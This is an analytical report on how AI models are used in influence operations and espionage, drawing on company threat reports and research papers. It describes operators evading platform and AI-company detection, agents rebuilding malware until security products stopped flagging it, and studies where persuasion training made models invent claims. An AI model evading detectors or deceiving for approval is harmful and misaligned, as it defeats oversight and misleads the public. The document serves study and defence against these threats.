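Anthropic and OpenAI assigned the ratings in the table themselves. Many of the operations delegated other things, but the third column lists only choices about where, when or with whom an operation communicated.

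| Operation | Main channels | Distribution choices known to be left to a model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (GTG-54004) | Fake accounts on one platform | None | One |
| Tech and Tariffs | Fake accounts on one platform | None | One |
| Nine-emdash Line | Fake accounts on several platforms | None | Two |
| French agency (GTG-54002) | Its own news sites and X accounts | None | Two |
| Malaysia (GTG-84005) | Its own X accounts and news site | None | Two |
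| Exile network (GTG-84006) | Its own broadcasters, social media and a cloned Telegram account | Possibly some, in live private chats | Two |
| Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | Livestreams and videos on three platforms | None | Three, though arguably Two |
| Emirati network (GTG-84002) | Fake accounts, a front organisation and possibly UN speakers | None | Three |
| IBI | A fake think tank and Telegram channels | None | Low Three |
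| Stop News | Its own accounts and apparent partnerships | None | Three in 2024 |
| Iranian institutions (GTG-34001) | Sympathetic and paid channels | None | Three |
| Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | None | Four |
| Bogus Bylines | Independent news outlets | None | Four |
| Dark Clark | Unwitting staff, schools and the press | None | Five |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Fake accounts | None | Not rated here, but no meaningful breakout |
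| Russian state-media desks (GTG-24015) | State media | None | Not rated |
| 2025 commercial network | More than 100 fake accounts on two platforms | Whether to like, share, comment or ignore | Not rated |

Fourteen of these operations have ratings. Six of the fourteen had access to broadcasters, partners or other channels with an audience: the exile network, Stop News, the Iranian institutions, the Central African station, Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark. Their median rating is 3.5. The other eight, which relied mainly on accounts and sites they had built, have a median of 2. All three operations rated Four or Five are among the six.

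This supports the view that reach depends on existing channels and human contacts, but the numbers are small and some classifications are debatable. For instance, IBI's Telegram channels had a real following, and the Emirati network may have got its speakers into the UN. OpenAI also compared the campaigns in Dark Clark's reports and found that those aimed at established media seemed to reach more people than those that used fake social media accounts.

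Part of the pattern also comes from the Breakout Scale's definitions. An operation enters Category Four when its message reaches traditional media, so one that starts on the radio can get a high rating even if hardly anyone listens. Anthropic gives no audience figures for Radio Lengo Songo.

Ratings depend heavily on how the scale is applied. The exile network had television, satellite and shortwave radio, yet Anthropic rated it Category Two because it distributed material through its own media and amplifier accounts. Wagner had founded the Central African station, so the same reasoning could apply to that operation. The main argument for the operation's higher rating is that local news outlets also carried the material, but this is convincing only if those outlets were independent.

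The Iranian institutions are another borderline case. One of them ran paid campaigns on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Channels that already support the government may show its propaganda to a large audience without reaching anyone new.

### What the ratings can't show about delegation

The three operations with the highest ratings used models for writing, advice and paperwork. OpenAI said that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines closely resembled complex operations from before the AI era, with AI making some of the work easier. This does not show that delegating distribution adds little, because the operation that clearly delegated it has no rating, and no published operation combined such delegation with access to a large outlet.

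Differences in resources could explain much of the pattern. A state-backed organisation can run a radio station, pay researchers and make deals with broadcasters. It also has staff to make its decisions, so it has less reason to delegate them to a model. A lone operator in Bangladesh has more reason to delegate but fewer ways to reach an audience. Wide reach could therefore go with little delegation even if delegating would help both kinds of operator.

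Early bans may add to this, because they probably hold down the ratings of heavily delegated operations the most. A ban can halt the whole operation if the operator depends on a model for everything. Dark Clark's users lost help with their fakes and reports when they were banned, but they still had a think tank and its employees.

Careless operators are also easier to catch. Linvill told NPR that Dark Clark was caught partly because its staff used ChatGPT to write reports. An operation with the same channels but more careful staff might never have appeared in the table.

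### Whether a model could gain access to an audience

An agent could probably do some of the work that people did in these cases. Bogus Bylines already used ChatGPT for pitches. An agent could also find outlets, study what they publish, and email their editors to pitch articles and answer questions. If it sent ten times as many pitches and editors accepted them at the same rate, the operation would have published almost 1,000 articles instead of 100. The rate would probably fall, because a limited number of outlets take articles from unknown writers, and editors who receive many more pitches may begin to check who the writers are.

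A model might also manage unwitting employees. The staff of the Social Research Center worked for an organisation whose supposed leader didn't exist, so the role may not have needed a human. A model could set research tasks and comment on drafts. But none of the reports describes a model doing this, and it would be risky for the operator because a suspicious employee could go to a journalist.

Other channels are harder to obtain this way. A model can draft an agreement to exchange airtime, but it cannot supply the airtime or a partner for the exchange. The operator in Bangui already had a station's airtime and a Russian state training programme to offer it to. A speaker at the UN has to appear in person or on video under a name that the organisers accept. An operator who already has such channels can use a model to produce content for them more cheaply, as the Russian state-media staff did.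 One who lacks them has to find an editor, an official or an employee to deceive.

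## Avoiding detection

Operators can lose their audience overnight if a platform finds and removes their accounts. To keep the accounts running and give the other stages more time to work, they try to hide that a machine wrote their text, that one organisation controls all the accounts, and which country they work from.

The clearest case of an operator delegating evasion to a model comes from espionage. In the published cases of influence operations, people seem to have written most of the rules for avoiding detection, and they made many mistakes.

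### What operators hide

According to Anthropic, the Russian speaker behind the Central African radio operation told Claude to drop the formatting habits that make AI text recognisable. The Malaysian platform had its roughly 1,000 accounts act like ordinary users for a while before using them, to hide their common control. Its fake news site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets without naming the source, so they looked like independent Malaysian reporting.

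Some operators also hide from the AI company. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

AI can obscure who is behind an operation even if nobody asks it to. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators have long taken sophisticated hacking as a sign of a state and crude hacking as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable clue, because lone hackers can now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team.

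### Why survival multiplies other gains

Suppose a platform sweeps for fake accounts at regular intervals, and an operation survives each sweep with probability s. It always faces the first sweep, faces the second with probability s, the third with probability s², and so on. On average it faces 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s) sweeps, including the one that ends it. That is 2 sweeps if s is 50%, 5 if it is 80%, and 20 if it is 95%.

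Small improvements matter most to operators who already hide well. Raising the chance of surviving each sweep from 50% to 55% makes an operation last 11% longer on average, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 sweeps to 20.

How much an operation gains from avoiding detection depends on what it achieves while its accounts stay up. An operation can survive 20 sweeps by a platform and still have no readers. New accounts are cheap, so an operator whose accounts have no followers loses little when a platform removes them. Avoiding detection is worth much more to an operator who has spent years building a following.

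Links between accounts can matter more than how convincing each account looks. Suppose an operator has 100 accounts, each with a 99% chance of escaping notice in a sweep. An unlinked account would last 100 sweeps on average. But if finding one account exposes all the rest, the network has only a 37% chance of surviving each sweep (0.99^100) and lasts about 1.6 sweeps on average.

The calculation assumes that s stays constant, but s may fall as platforms learn what to look for or rise as operators learn what gets them caught.

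### The agents that rebuilt their own malware

The espionage case is GTG-20006, a Russian operation that Anthropic connects to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When a product flagged a tool, the agents identified what had triggered the detection, changed and rebuilt the tool, and checked again. They repeated this until no product detected the tool, which was then ready for use against victims. The human operator intervened mainly to refine the written instructions for these workflows.

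This part of the operation ran unsupervised, although a person still chose the targets. The decision was also unusually easy to delegate, because a security product either flags a file or doesn't, so the agents could tell at once whether a change had worked. Someone running fake accounts rarely gets feedback this clear, because a platform may watch an account for weeks before removing it and may never explain why. That may be one reason comparable loops haven't appeared in published reports of influence operations.

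Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. A new detection could once slow attackers down by forcing them to rework their tools. Anthropic says a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders produce them. It limits part of this claim to "static detections alone", which recognise known features of a file.

With that limit, the claim is plausible. If an agent can easily rebuild a tool, recognising the old version doesn't help defenders much. But Anthropic doesn't say how many times the agents rebuilt the tools, how long each round took, or how long the new versions went unnoticed, so we can't tell how much the loop prolonged the operation.

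Other defences work better. A rebuilt program still has to do something suspicious, such as collect passwords or send out large amounts of data, and defenders can watch for that behaviour. The group also registered its own devices on victims' accounts, which leaves traces that don't depend on what the malware looks like. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on how the group attacked hotel guests through compromised WiFi, though perhaps only after the group's methods had done a lot of damage.

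Tracking and blocking attackers' infrastructure is a weaker defence than it used to be. Investigators can connect attacks that share servers or web domains, but GTG-20006 had also automated registering domains and setting up servers, so blocking them one at a time does little to hinder the group. Patterns in how it sets them up may remain useful to investigators for longer.

Attackers can also target the software that watches for suspicious behaviour. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, used AI to search for flaws in a major intrusion-detection product and found several that were previously unknown. Some of GTG-20006's malware blocked security updates on victims' computers, which suggests that the group didn't rely on rebuilding alone.

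### Rules written by people

Influence operators mostly used models to apply evasion rules that people had chosen. Members of the Iranian exile network, for example, wrote instructions for avoiding detection into their shared agent's memory files.

The Malaysian platform may be an exception, because its developers used Claude to build the part of the system that helped accounts avoid detection. Anthropic doesn't establish whether Claude also chose how the accounts should behave.

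Many of the operators gave themselves away. The French advertising agency's 70 or so news sites looked independent, but they shared hosting and a single deployment identifier, and the agency had registered their domains within a ten-week period. The sites also published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Accounts in the Emirati network posted almost the same graphics on the same day under the same hashtag.

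The Iranian operators concealed their location with VPNs but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. Some of their documents had the institution's branding in the footer. Hackers made similar mistakes. A ShinyHunters affiliate known as "frkoo" exposed the address of one of his servers and the access tokens for several of his Telegram bots.

Sharing information between companies also helped. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offending on its own platform.

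Delegating more to a model might have prevented some of the operators' mistakes. For instance, a model could notice that two accounts were about to post the same graphic. But it can't stop an official from telling it who he works for. And the more an operator delegates to a hosted model, the more the company running it can read, a risk that GTG-20006 also took.

### Detecting AI-run accounts as a group

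A single fluent post offers few clues, so researchers increasingly compare accounts with each other. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this method assumes real users behave with some individuality, so a group of accounts that lacks it may be coordinated. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that AI agents could weaken this method by varying what they write while working towards a shared goal. Olejnik suggests, however, that AI personas may be too consistent, since real people vary more from one conversation to the next.

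Researchers report detector accuracy in two main ways. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake account above a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. F1, which also has a maximum of 1, combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fake accounts that the detector flags.

Even when writing style is the only evidence, bots are easier to detect from several posts than from one. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. On single posts, the best detector had an AUC of 0.97 on the researchers' own data, but none did better than 0.72 on posts from a real network of Twitter bots that used ChatGPT. Averaging the scores of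 all of an account's posts raised the best AUC on the real network to 0.99.

That network was an easy case, because the bots' own posts had given them away and models wrote less convincingly at the time. Text from the larger of the two models in the study was also harder to detect. Many real people now write with AI, so machine-written text doesn't prove that an account is fake.

Changes in accounts' behaviour can also help identify manipulation campaigns. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) measured how much each account's actions and the kinds of content it posted changed from one session to the next. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways. Across 32 real campaigns on Twitter, the method had an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a check for synchronised posting and 0.53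 for a check for shared retweets. On the ChatGPT network, it scored 0.94, while both simpler checks reached 0.99.

For each campaign, the detector had learned from other accounts in the same campaign. The results therefore show that it can find the remaining members of a network that investigators have partly uncovered, which is easier than finding a new network.

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested detectors on the harder problem, using 20 Twitter campaigns exposed between 2018 and 2021. They also built simulated agents that chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and trained some of them to evade detection. The table gives F1 scores for four detectors. The last column is for the agents that were hardest to detect, which had already trained against a separate detector.

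| Detector | Operator it was trained on | Operator it had not seen | Evading agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of each account's posts | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Text and links between accounts | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Tian and Rizoiu, trained on past campaigns only | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Tian and Rizoiu, trained on simulated agents | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

All four detectors did well on familiar operators. On a new operator, the text-only detector was close to guessing, but the one that also used links between accounts kept much of its accuracy. This supports the idea that using account links for detection is among the more durable defences.

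A detector trained only on past campaigns missed 43% of the adaptive agents. Training on simulated agents cut this to 15%. But the improved detector, once frozen, missed 18% to 23% of new agents trained to evade it. Defenders would therefore have to keep retraining it.

The accuracy figures also overstate how well detectors would work on a platform, because these tests used equal numbers of real and fake accounts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake. The improved detector, which misses 15% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 10% of real ones, would find 85 of the fakes but also flag 990 real accounts, so only about 8% of flagged accounts would be fake. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) adds that random sampling inflates results and recommends testing detectors on real users who post as often as bots do.

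### Staying hidden costs reach

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, written entirely by a language model, to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels. Each detector looked for one trait (identical text, shared links or synchronised posting) and caught only campaigns with that trait.

A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, with an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign that posted its message often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found an average of one campaign channel in one test and 0.3 in another.

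Making the detector sensitive enough to catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign also made it flag about 17% of the real channels. It flagged 30% of the real channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but none of the Israeli ones, though some of the groups compared were small. A platform that acted on such results automatically would silence some political communities far more than others.

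All the detectors failed on campaigns placed in a simulated Telegram where a model also wrote the ordinary posts. The channels resembled each other so much that a coordinated campaign didn't stand out. Real platforms are still far more varied, but detection could get harder as more ordinary users write with AI.

A quiet campaign also shows people its message less often, so operators may have to choose between avoiding detection and reaching people. Tian and Rizoiu found some evidence of this trade-off. Agents rewarded only for engagement moved towards the rapid, emotional retweeting seen in past campaigns, and a fixed detector caught them more often.

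The trade-off wasn't strict, however. Agents that had first learned what attracts engagement and then learned to evade survived a fixed detector 25 percentage points more often than agents that copied past campaigns. They also kept a predicted gain of about 19 reactions per post. That prediction came from a statistical model, so we don't know whether an operator could do the same with real people.

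## Adapting to results

An influence operator running real accounts has to learn what attracts engagement from people, whose reactions are slower and harder to interpret than a simulation's. Delegating this learning to an AI agent could add a lot to the threat, because better feedback can improve the choice of targets, messages and channels. But there is very little public evidence that operators have done this.

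### The adaptation loop

An operator adapts by acting, measuring the response, comparing the results, and changing something before acting again. A model can take over any of these steps if it has the right data.

| Step | What a model can do | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Write several versions of a message and post them | A record of which account posted which version, and when |
| Measure | Collect reactions and sort replies | Reactions from real people, excluding the operation's own accounts |
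| Compare | Judge which version did better | Enough reactions to each version, from similar audiences |
| Change | Drop weak versions, write new ones or try another audience | The comparison, and the operator's aim and limits |

Picking the version with the most likes takes only a short script, and advertisers have tested ads this way for years. A language model adds more when it reads thousands of replies, works out what people objected to, and writes new versions that answer the objections.

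An operator can also delegate part of the loop. In its pilot, the intelligence vendor S2T had Claude score sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommend counter-narratives, but the client would still have decided what to do with the recommendations.

### What selection can gain

Suppose an operator tries k versions of a message and keeps the one with the best measured result. If the results follow a bell curve, the winner's result will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average when k is 10, and 2.51 when k is 100. Part of that lead is luck, so the expected gain in true effect is:

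Gain = (standard deviations above average) × (correlation between measured and true effect) × (spread of true effects)

Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the correlation is 0.3, and the operator tries 100 versions. The winning version should shift its readers' opinions by about 0.75 points more than an average version would (2.51 × 0.3 × 1). With perfect measurement, the gain would be 2.51 points.

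Trying more versions helps less and less. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* predicts that groups of agents may run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions faster than people could. But the winner among a million versions would be only 4.86 standard deviations above average, so even if the correlation stayed the same, the gain would be less than twice the gain from 100 versions.

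The correlation would probably fall, because each version would get fewer readers. Suppose people's opinions on a scale of 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, and the operator surveys 62 readers of each version. Chance alone then moves each version's average by about 3.2 points, much more than the true spread of 1 point, so the correlation is only about 0.3. Testing 100 versions this way takes 6,200 people. The operator would do better to show the same 6,200 people only ten versions, which would raise the correlation to about 0.7 and the gain to about 1.1 points.

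Gains can also add up over several rounds. If the operator writes 100 new versions of the winner and they vary as much as the first set did, a second round adds another 0.75 points. The versions would probably become more alike, though, so each round would add less.

### Why likes and views are poor measures

Most operators can't survey thousands of readers, so they are likely to judge whether a post persuades people by its likes and views, which are free and arrive within hours. But people who like a political post probably agreed with it already, and people whose minds it changes may not react at all. A view shows at most that the post appeared on a screen. Collecting more likes reduces the effect of chance but still doesn't measure whether posts change minds.

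The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation shows that view counts can be a poor measure of changes in opinion. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, so these findings don't prove that it failed.

Fake reactions make the problem worse. According to Anthropic, the Malaysian election platform's dashboards counted likes and views from its own fake accounts, so a model told to maximise those numbers could succeed without reaching any voters.

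A few lucky posts can also mislead an operator. Elon Musk shared a meme on X mocking Zelenskyy that, according to leaked records, came from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind Doppelganger. The meme got 86,000 reshares, according to FinChannel. A model comparing memes by reshares would copy this one, although much of its success may have come from Musk sharing it.

Many operations get no likes on most of their posts, as was true of the networks Twitter removed in 2022, so they wouldn't have even a misleading signal to learn from.

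Likes predict reach better than they predict persuasion, because platforms tend to show people more of what gets reactions. An operation that chooses versions of its posts by likes could therefore gain readers even if the posts became no more convincing, and those extra readers could matter far more to the operator than a 0.75-point shift in opinion per reader.

### Training a model on its audience

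An operator can train the model itself on people's reactions instead of picking the best message. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to persuade, but *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what else changes when a model competes for approval. El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to win over the audience while staying faithful to the source.

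For each item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them and explained their choices. One version of the training taught the model to imitate the winning messages. The other also taught it to predict the explanations, and usually worked somewhat better.

The table shows the results of the second method. The trained model competed against its untrained version, so 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

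| Task | Model | Share of choices won | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although nobody had asked for it. The largest increase was 189%, for Qwen's social media posts, but more than 95% of those posts still passed the check. Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

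In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen trained by a different method. In the election results for the same model and training method, vote share and disinformation both still rise.

"Disinformation" is also defined narrowly here, as any number that wasn't in the source, such as a death toll of 80 in a post about a bombing when the article said at least 78. This definition would exclude a false story without numbers but include a correct figure that the model drew from its training data.

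El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience. They had described the members of the first audience with short biographies, some of fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They described the second audience only by traits such as age, education and income. As before, the models learned to win more often, and misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements increased. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. So whether competition produces false claims seems to depend on the audience.

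They also tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to those of the untrained model in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The choices came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs of descriptions, and El and Zou treated every choice as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. They didn't test the campaign statements or social media posts on people.

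Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect in a different setting. Their models played prosecutors in 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A simulated juror reported its probability of convicting, and training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising it. When the juror started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised the probability to about 59% before training and to 96% after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

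Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief. The models didn't need to lie to succeed, but the reward didn't depend on whether they persuaded honestly. They also became worse at recognising claims they had made up, so an operator couldn't rely on the model to point them out. The same model played the juror and checked the claims, which is one weakness of the study.

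Wei and colleagues reduced the problem most effectively by combining guidance on honest persuasion with penalties for dishonesty. A covert operator would have little reason to use either. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election task as unsafe, but no company can impose such a check on someone training an open-weight model privately. Each of El and Zou's training runs on the small models took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

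An operator who delegates adaptation can therefore also delegate the choice of what to claim. The operator might ask only for more approval and get false claims they never requested. These claims could increase the harm, but they could also hurt the operation if they are easy to disprove.

### Automatic course changes in real operations

GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the best-known candidate for an influence operation that adapts automatically. Goldstein and Benson published an archive of its leaked internal papers in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The company's claims, the systems it built and the campaigns it ran are easy to confuse.

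GoLaxy called its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. Thomson, writing for The Register, quotes the company as saying that it could already "target in real time" and "perform rapid counterattacks".

GoLaxy's working systems seem to have been less advanced. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, drew on the leaked papers, procurement records and company websites. She found that GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that produce and spread comments, reposts and likes autonomously, but judged that fully autonomous systems were still "largely in a testing phase" and that most systems in the industry depended on human operators. GoLaxy also seems to have been short of money and to have struggled to create fake personas on Facebook.

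Accounts of what GoLaxy did in practice vary. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company was already carrying out subtle AI-driven operations. Vanderbilt University (2025), where they work, described campaigns that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage and didn't yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. There is no well-documented case of GoLaxy's software changing a campaign because of how people reacted.

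The company did change course in one respect. Western platforms kept detecting its accounts, so it moved from bulk automation to accounts that behaved more like individual people. But the aim was to evade detection, and the company's staff apparently made the change.

Other Chinese firms sell many parts of an adaptation loop. They monitor public opinion for government offices, warn of growing criticism and manage the people who post comments in response. However, the feedback in these systems may be more about the workers than the readers. One commenting system, made by Beijing Wisdom Star, mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance.

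A more recent report, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), describes campaigns that came closer to full automation. It cites American officials and security researchers who said that agents had handled every stage of several campaigns. The agents opened fake accounts, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. But the campaigns were crude, and agents can do all of this without learning from the audience.

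The influence operations that Anthropic exposed in 2026 mostly followed fixed routines, such as the Kenyan operator's batches of tweets. In Bangladesh, the operator's script scheduled videos a month ahead, so the operation could hardly react to how viewers had responded the night before.

### Rarity or poor visibility

These gaps in the record could mean that automatic adaptation is rare, or that outsiders can't see it, since platforms see the reactions and AI companies see the model's choices. But poor visibility doesn't fully explain the gaps, because when an operator sends results back to a hosted model and asks what to change, the company can read the request. In the Russian espionage case, Anthropic saw agents rebuild their tools after detection. If similar loops were common in influence operations that use Claude, Anthropic would probably have seen them in at least some cases.

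This reasoning doesn't cover operators who run open-weight models, the kind that Frenkel and colleagues describe. Automatic adaptation therefore seems rare among the operations that AI companies can observe, but we don't know how common it is elsewhere.

### How much adaptation could add

The best argument for ranking adaptation highest is that it can improve every other stage. An agent that adapts to results can learn which audiences respond, which messages spread and which channels are worth paying for, and these gains can build up over time. Once running, it also needs no staff. In Olejnik and colleagues' simulation, a managing agent revised the campaign's guidance without human help.

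Saving labour can't justify that ranking, because adaptation took up only 5% of the budget in the earlier worked example. Free adaptation would also have to raise each campaign's chance of success from 2% to about 3.8% to double expected harm, as free content did. It would have to raise that chance to about 7.6% to match the fourfold increase from better distribution.

Slow and noisy feedback makes such improvements difficult. An operation aimed at an election gets only one final result, which arrives too late to change anything. In the meantime, the news changes, platforms remove accounts and other campaigns affect the same voters. A model may react to these events faster than a person, but if the measurements are poor, it will mostly react to noise.

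Simulated audiences could remove much of the delay, since an operator could test thousands of messages before posting any. El and Zou's test with real people suggests that this can work for product descriptions. If it worked equally well for politics, the case for ranking adaptation highest would be much stronger. But simulated readers are always shown the message, so an operator can't learn from them how to get real people to see it.

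Private conversations also provide faster feedback than public posts, because the other person answers within minutes. If one argument fails, a model can try another. The exile network that impersonated an Iranian activist could have adapted this way, although Anthropic doesn't report whether the network compared results across conversations.

On current evidence, adapting to results probably helps an operator most if they already have an audience. A broadcaster or a popular channel gets enough reactions to learn from, while an operator whose posts get no likes has almost nothing to adapt to. An operator with an audience can also use even a small improvement many times.

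## Letting one model run the whole campaign

If a platform removes twenty of an operation's accounts, someone has to decide which other accounts take over their conversations, what those accounts will post, and whether to keep pushing the same story. Making these decisions is orchestration. An operator who delegates orchestration to a model sets the aim and leaves the rest to the model.

Having a model coordinate a campaign could plausibly add more to the threat than having it carry out any single stage, but no published evidence shows that it does. Agents have run whole campaigns in tests and apparently on real platforms. Published work has not compared these with campaigns in which models do the same work but a person coordinates it.

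That comparison matters because delegating several stages together can add more risk than the sum of their separate effects, even without orchestration. In the earlier worked example, delegating content and distribution together added far more risk than the two did separately, although no model decided how they fitted together. Only an increase beyond that should be attributed to orchestration.

The example also left out the cost of coordination. Suppose a human coordinator adds 10 to the cost of each campaign. When people do everything, coordination makes up 10 of the total cost of 110, so making it free would allow 10% more campaigns on the same budget. Once content and distribution are free, the total is only 35, and making coordination free would allow 40% more. An operator therefore gains most from delegating coordination after delegating the expensive stages.

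### The argument about fabricated consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science* by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors, makes the best-known argument that coordinated agents are especially dangerous. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared aim in different voices. The agents also adapt to reactions in real time, can work on several platforms and need little human oversight.

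The argument is that a reader who sees the same opinion from many apparently unrelated people may adopt it because it seems widely held.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each independent person who endorses it raises the odds by 20%. After ten endorsements, the odds are 6.2 to 1, a probability of 86%. If the reader knew that one operator ran all ten accounts, they would count at most one endorsement, and the probability would be at most 55%. Real readers don't calculate like this, but the example shows what orchestration could contribute. The ten posts are more persuasive than one only if they seem independent, and someone has to maintain that appearance.

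The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them varies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models write text that readers take for a person's | Shown in experiments |
| One operator runs many lasting personas towards a shared aim | Shown in simulations and, in a crude form, on real platforms |
| The personas differ enough to look independent | Partly shown, against some detectors |
| Real people in several communities see many of them agreeing | Forecast |
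| Those people mistake this for real agreement and change their views | Forecast, based on how people respond to their peers |
| They repeat the message, which spreads it further | Forecast |

Schroeder and colleagues describe the ways swarms could lead to political harm as conditional, and they expect the outcome to depend on how platforms rank posts and moderate accounts.

The fourth step is probably the weakest. To create an impression of consensus, an operation has to reach the same person through several accounts, which is harder than reaching them once. If each of ten accounts independently had a 1% chance of reaching a given reader, the chance that at least three did would be about 1 in 9,000. Recommendation systems could raise that chance a lot by showing people more of the topics they have already viewed. Agents could also all reply in one busy discussion, where a reader would see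 many of them in a single visit.

The article gives a reason to doubt that swarms would keep working. If AI-written posts flood a platform, its ranking system and users may start to rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. The article's concern is that this would silence ordinary people, but it would also hurt new fake accounts, which lack all three.

Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of the Internet Research Agency's weak results in 2016 to the limits of human labour, which made the operation expensive and slow to revise. But the agency already had many staff coordinating its accounts. A small number of users saw most of its posts, and it isn't clear that faster coordination would have widened that audience.

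The argument is stronger for harassment, because the operator has to influence only the victim. Schroeder and colleagues expect thousands of personas to be able to attack a journalist or dissident while appearing spontaneous, and to adjust to the victim's responses. The victim may withdraw from public life before anyone can show that the critics were fake.

Another route is to plant text for AI companies to collect as training data. The article cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which appears to do this by duplicating articles across hundreds of web domains with few human visitors. This needs little orchestration, since identical copies seem to be enough.

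### Campaigns that agents ran

The closest real-world case to a swarm is a set of campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported in the *New York Times* on September 18, 2026. Groups in Iran, China and Israel used Chinese open-weight models to build hundreds of agents for Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, and in most cases switched off the models' safeguards.

American officials' claim that agents handled every stage may be too strong. The article's examples range from creating accounts to coordinating messages, but they don't include agents choosing the target country or revising the campaign after studying its results. Meta wrote in August 2026 that AI is now part of systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention", but it gave no details, and adapting content could just mean rewriting it for another audience.

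ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer version of the *Times* story, gives the most detail about the Iranian campaign. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

That is far more than the 172 followers of Stop News's main X account for Africa, but it's hard to interpret. The article doesn't say how many accounts shared the followers or how anyone checked that they were real people. A group of 283 accounts that all followed each other would also produce about 80,000 follows. Tagging journalists could have led to much wider coverage, but the article doesn't report any resulting coverage.

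Officials traced one of the two Israeli campaigns to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The campaign's agents commented on posts about Israel's upcoming election, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports that IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, called the work defensive research on how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models.

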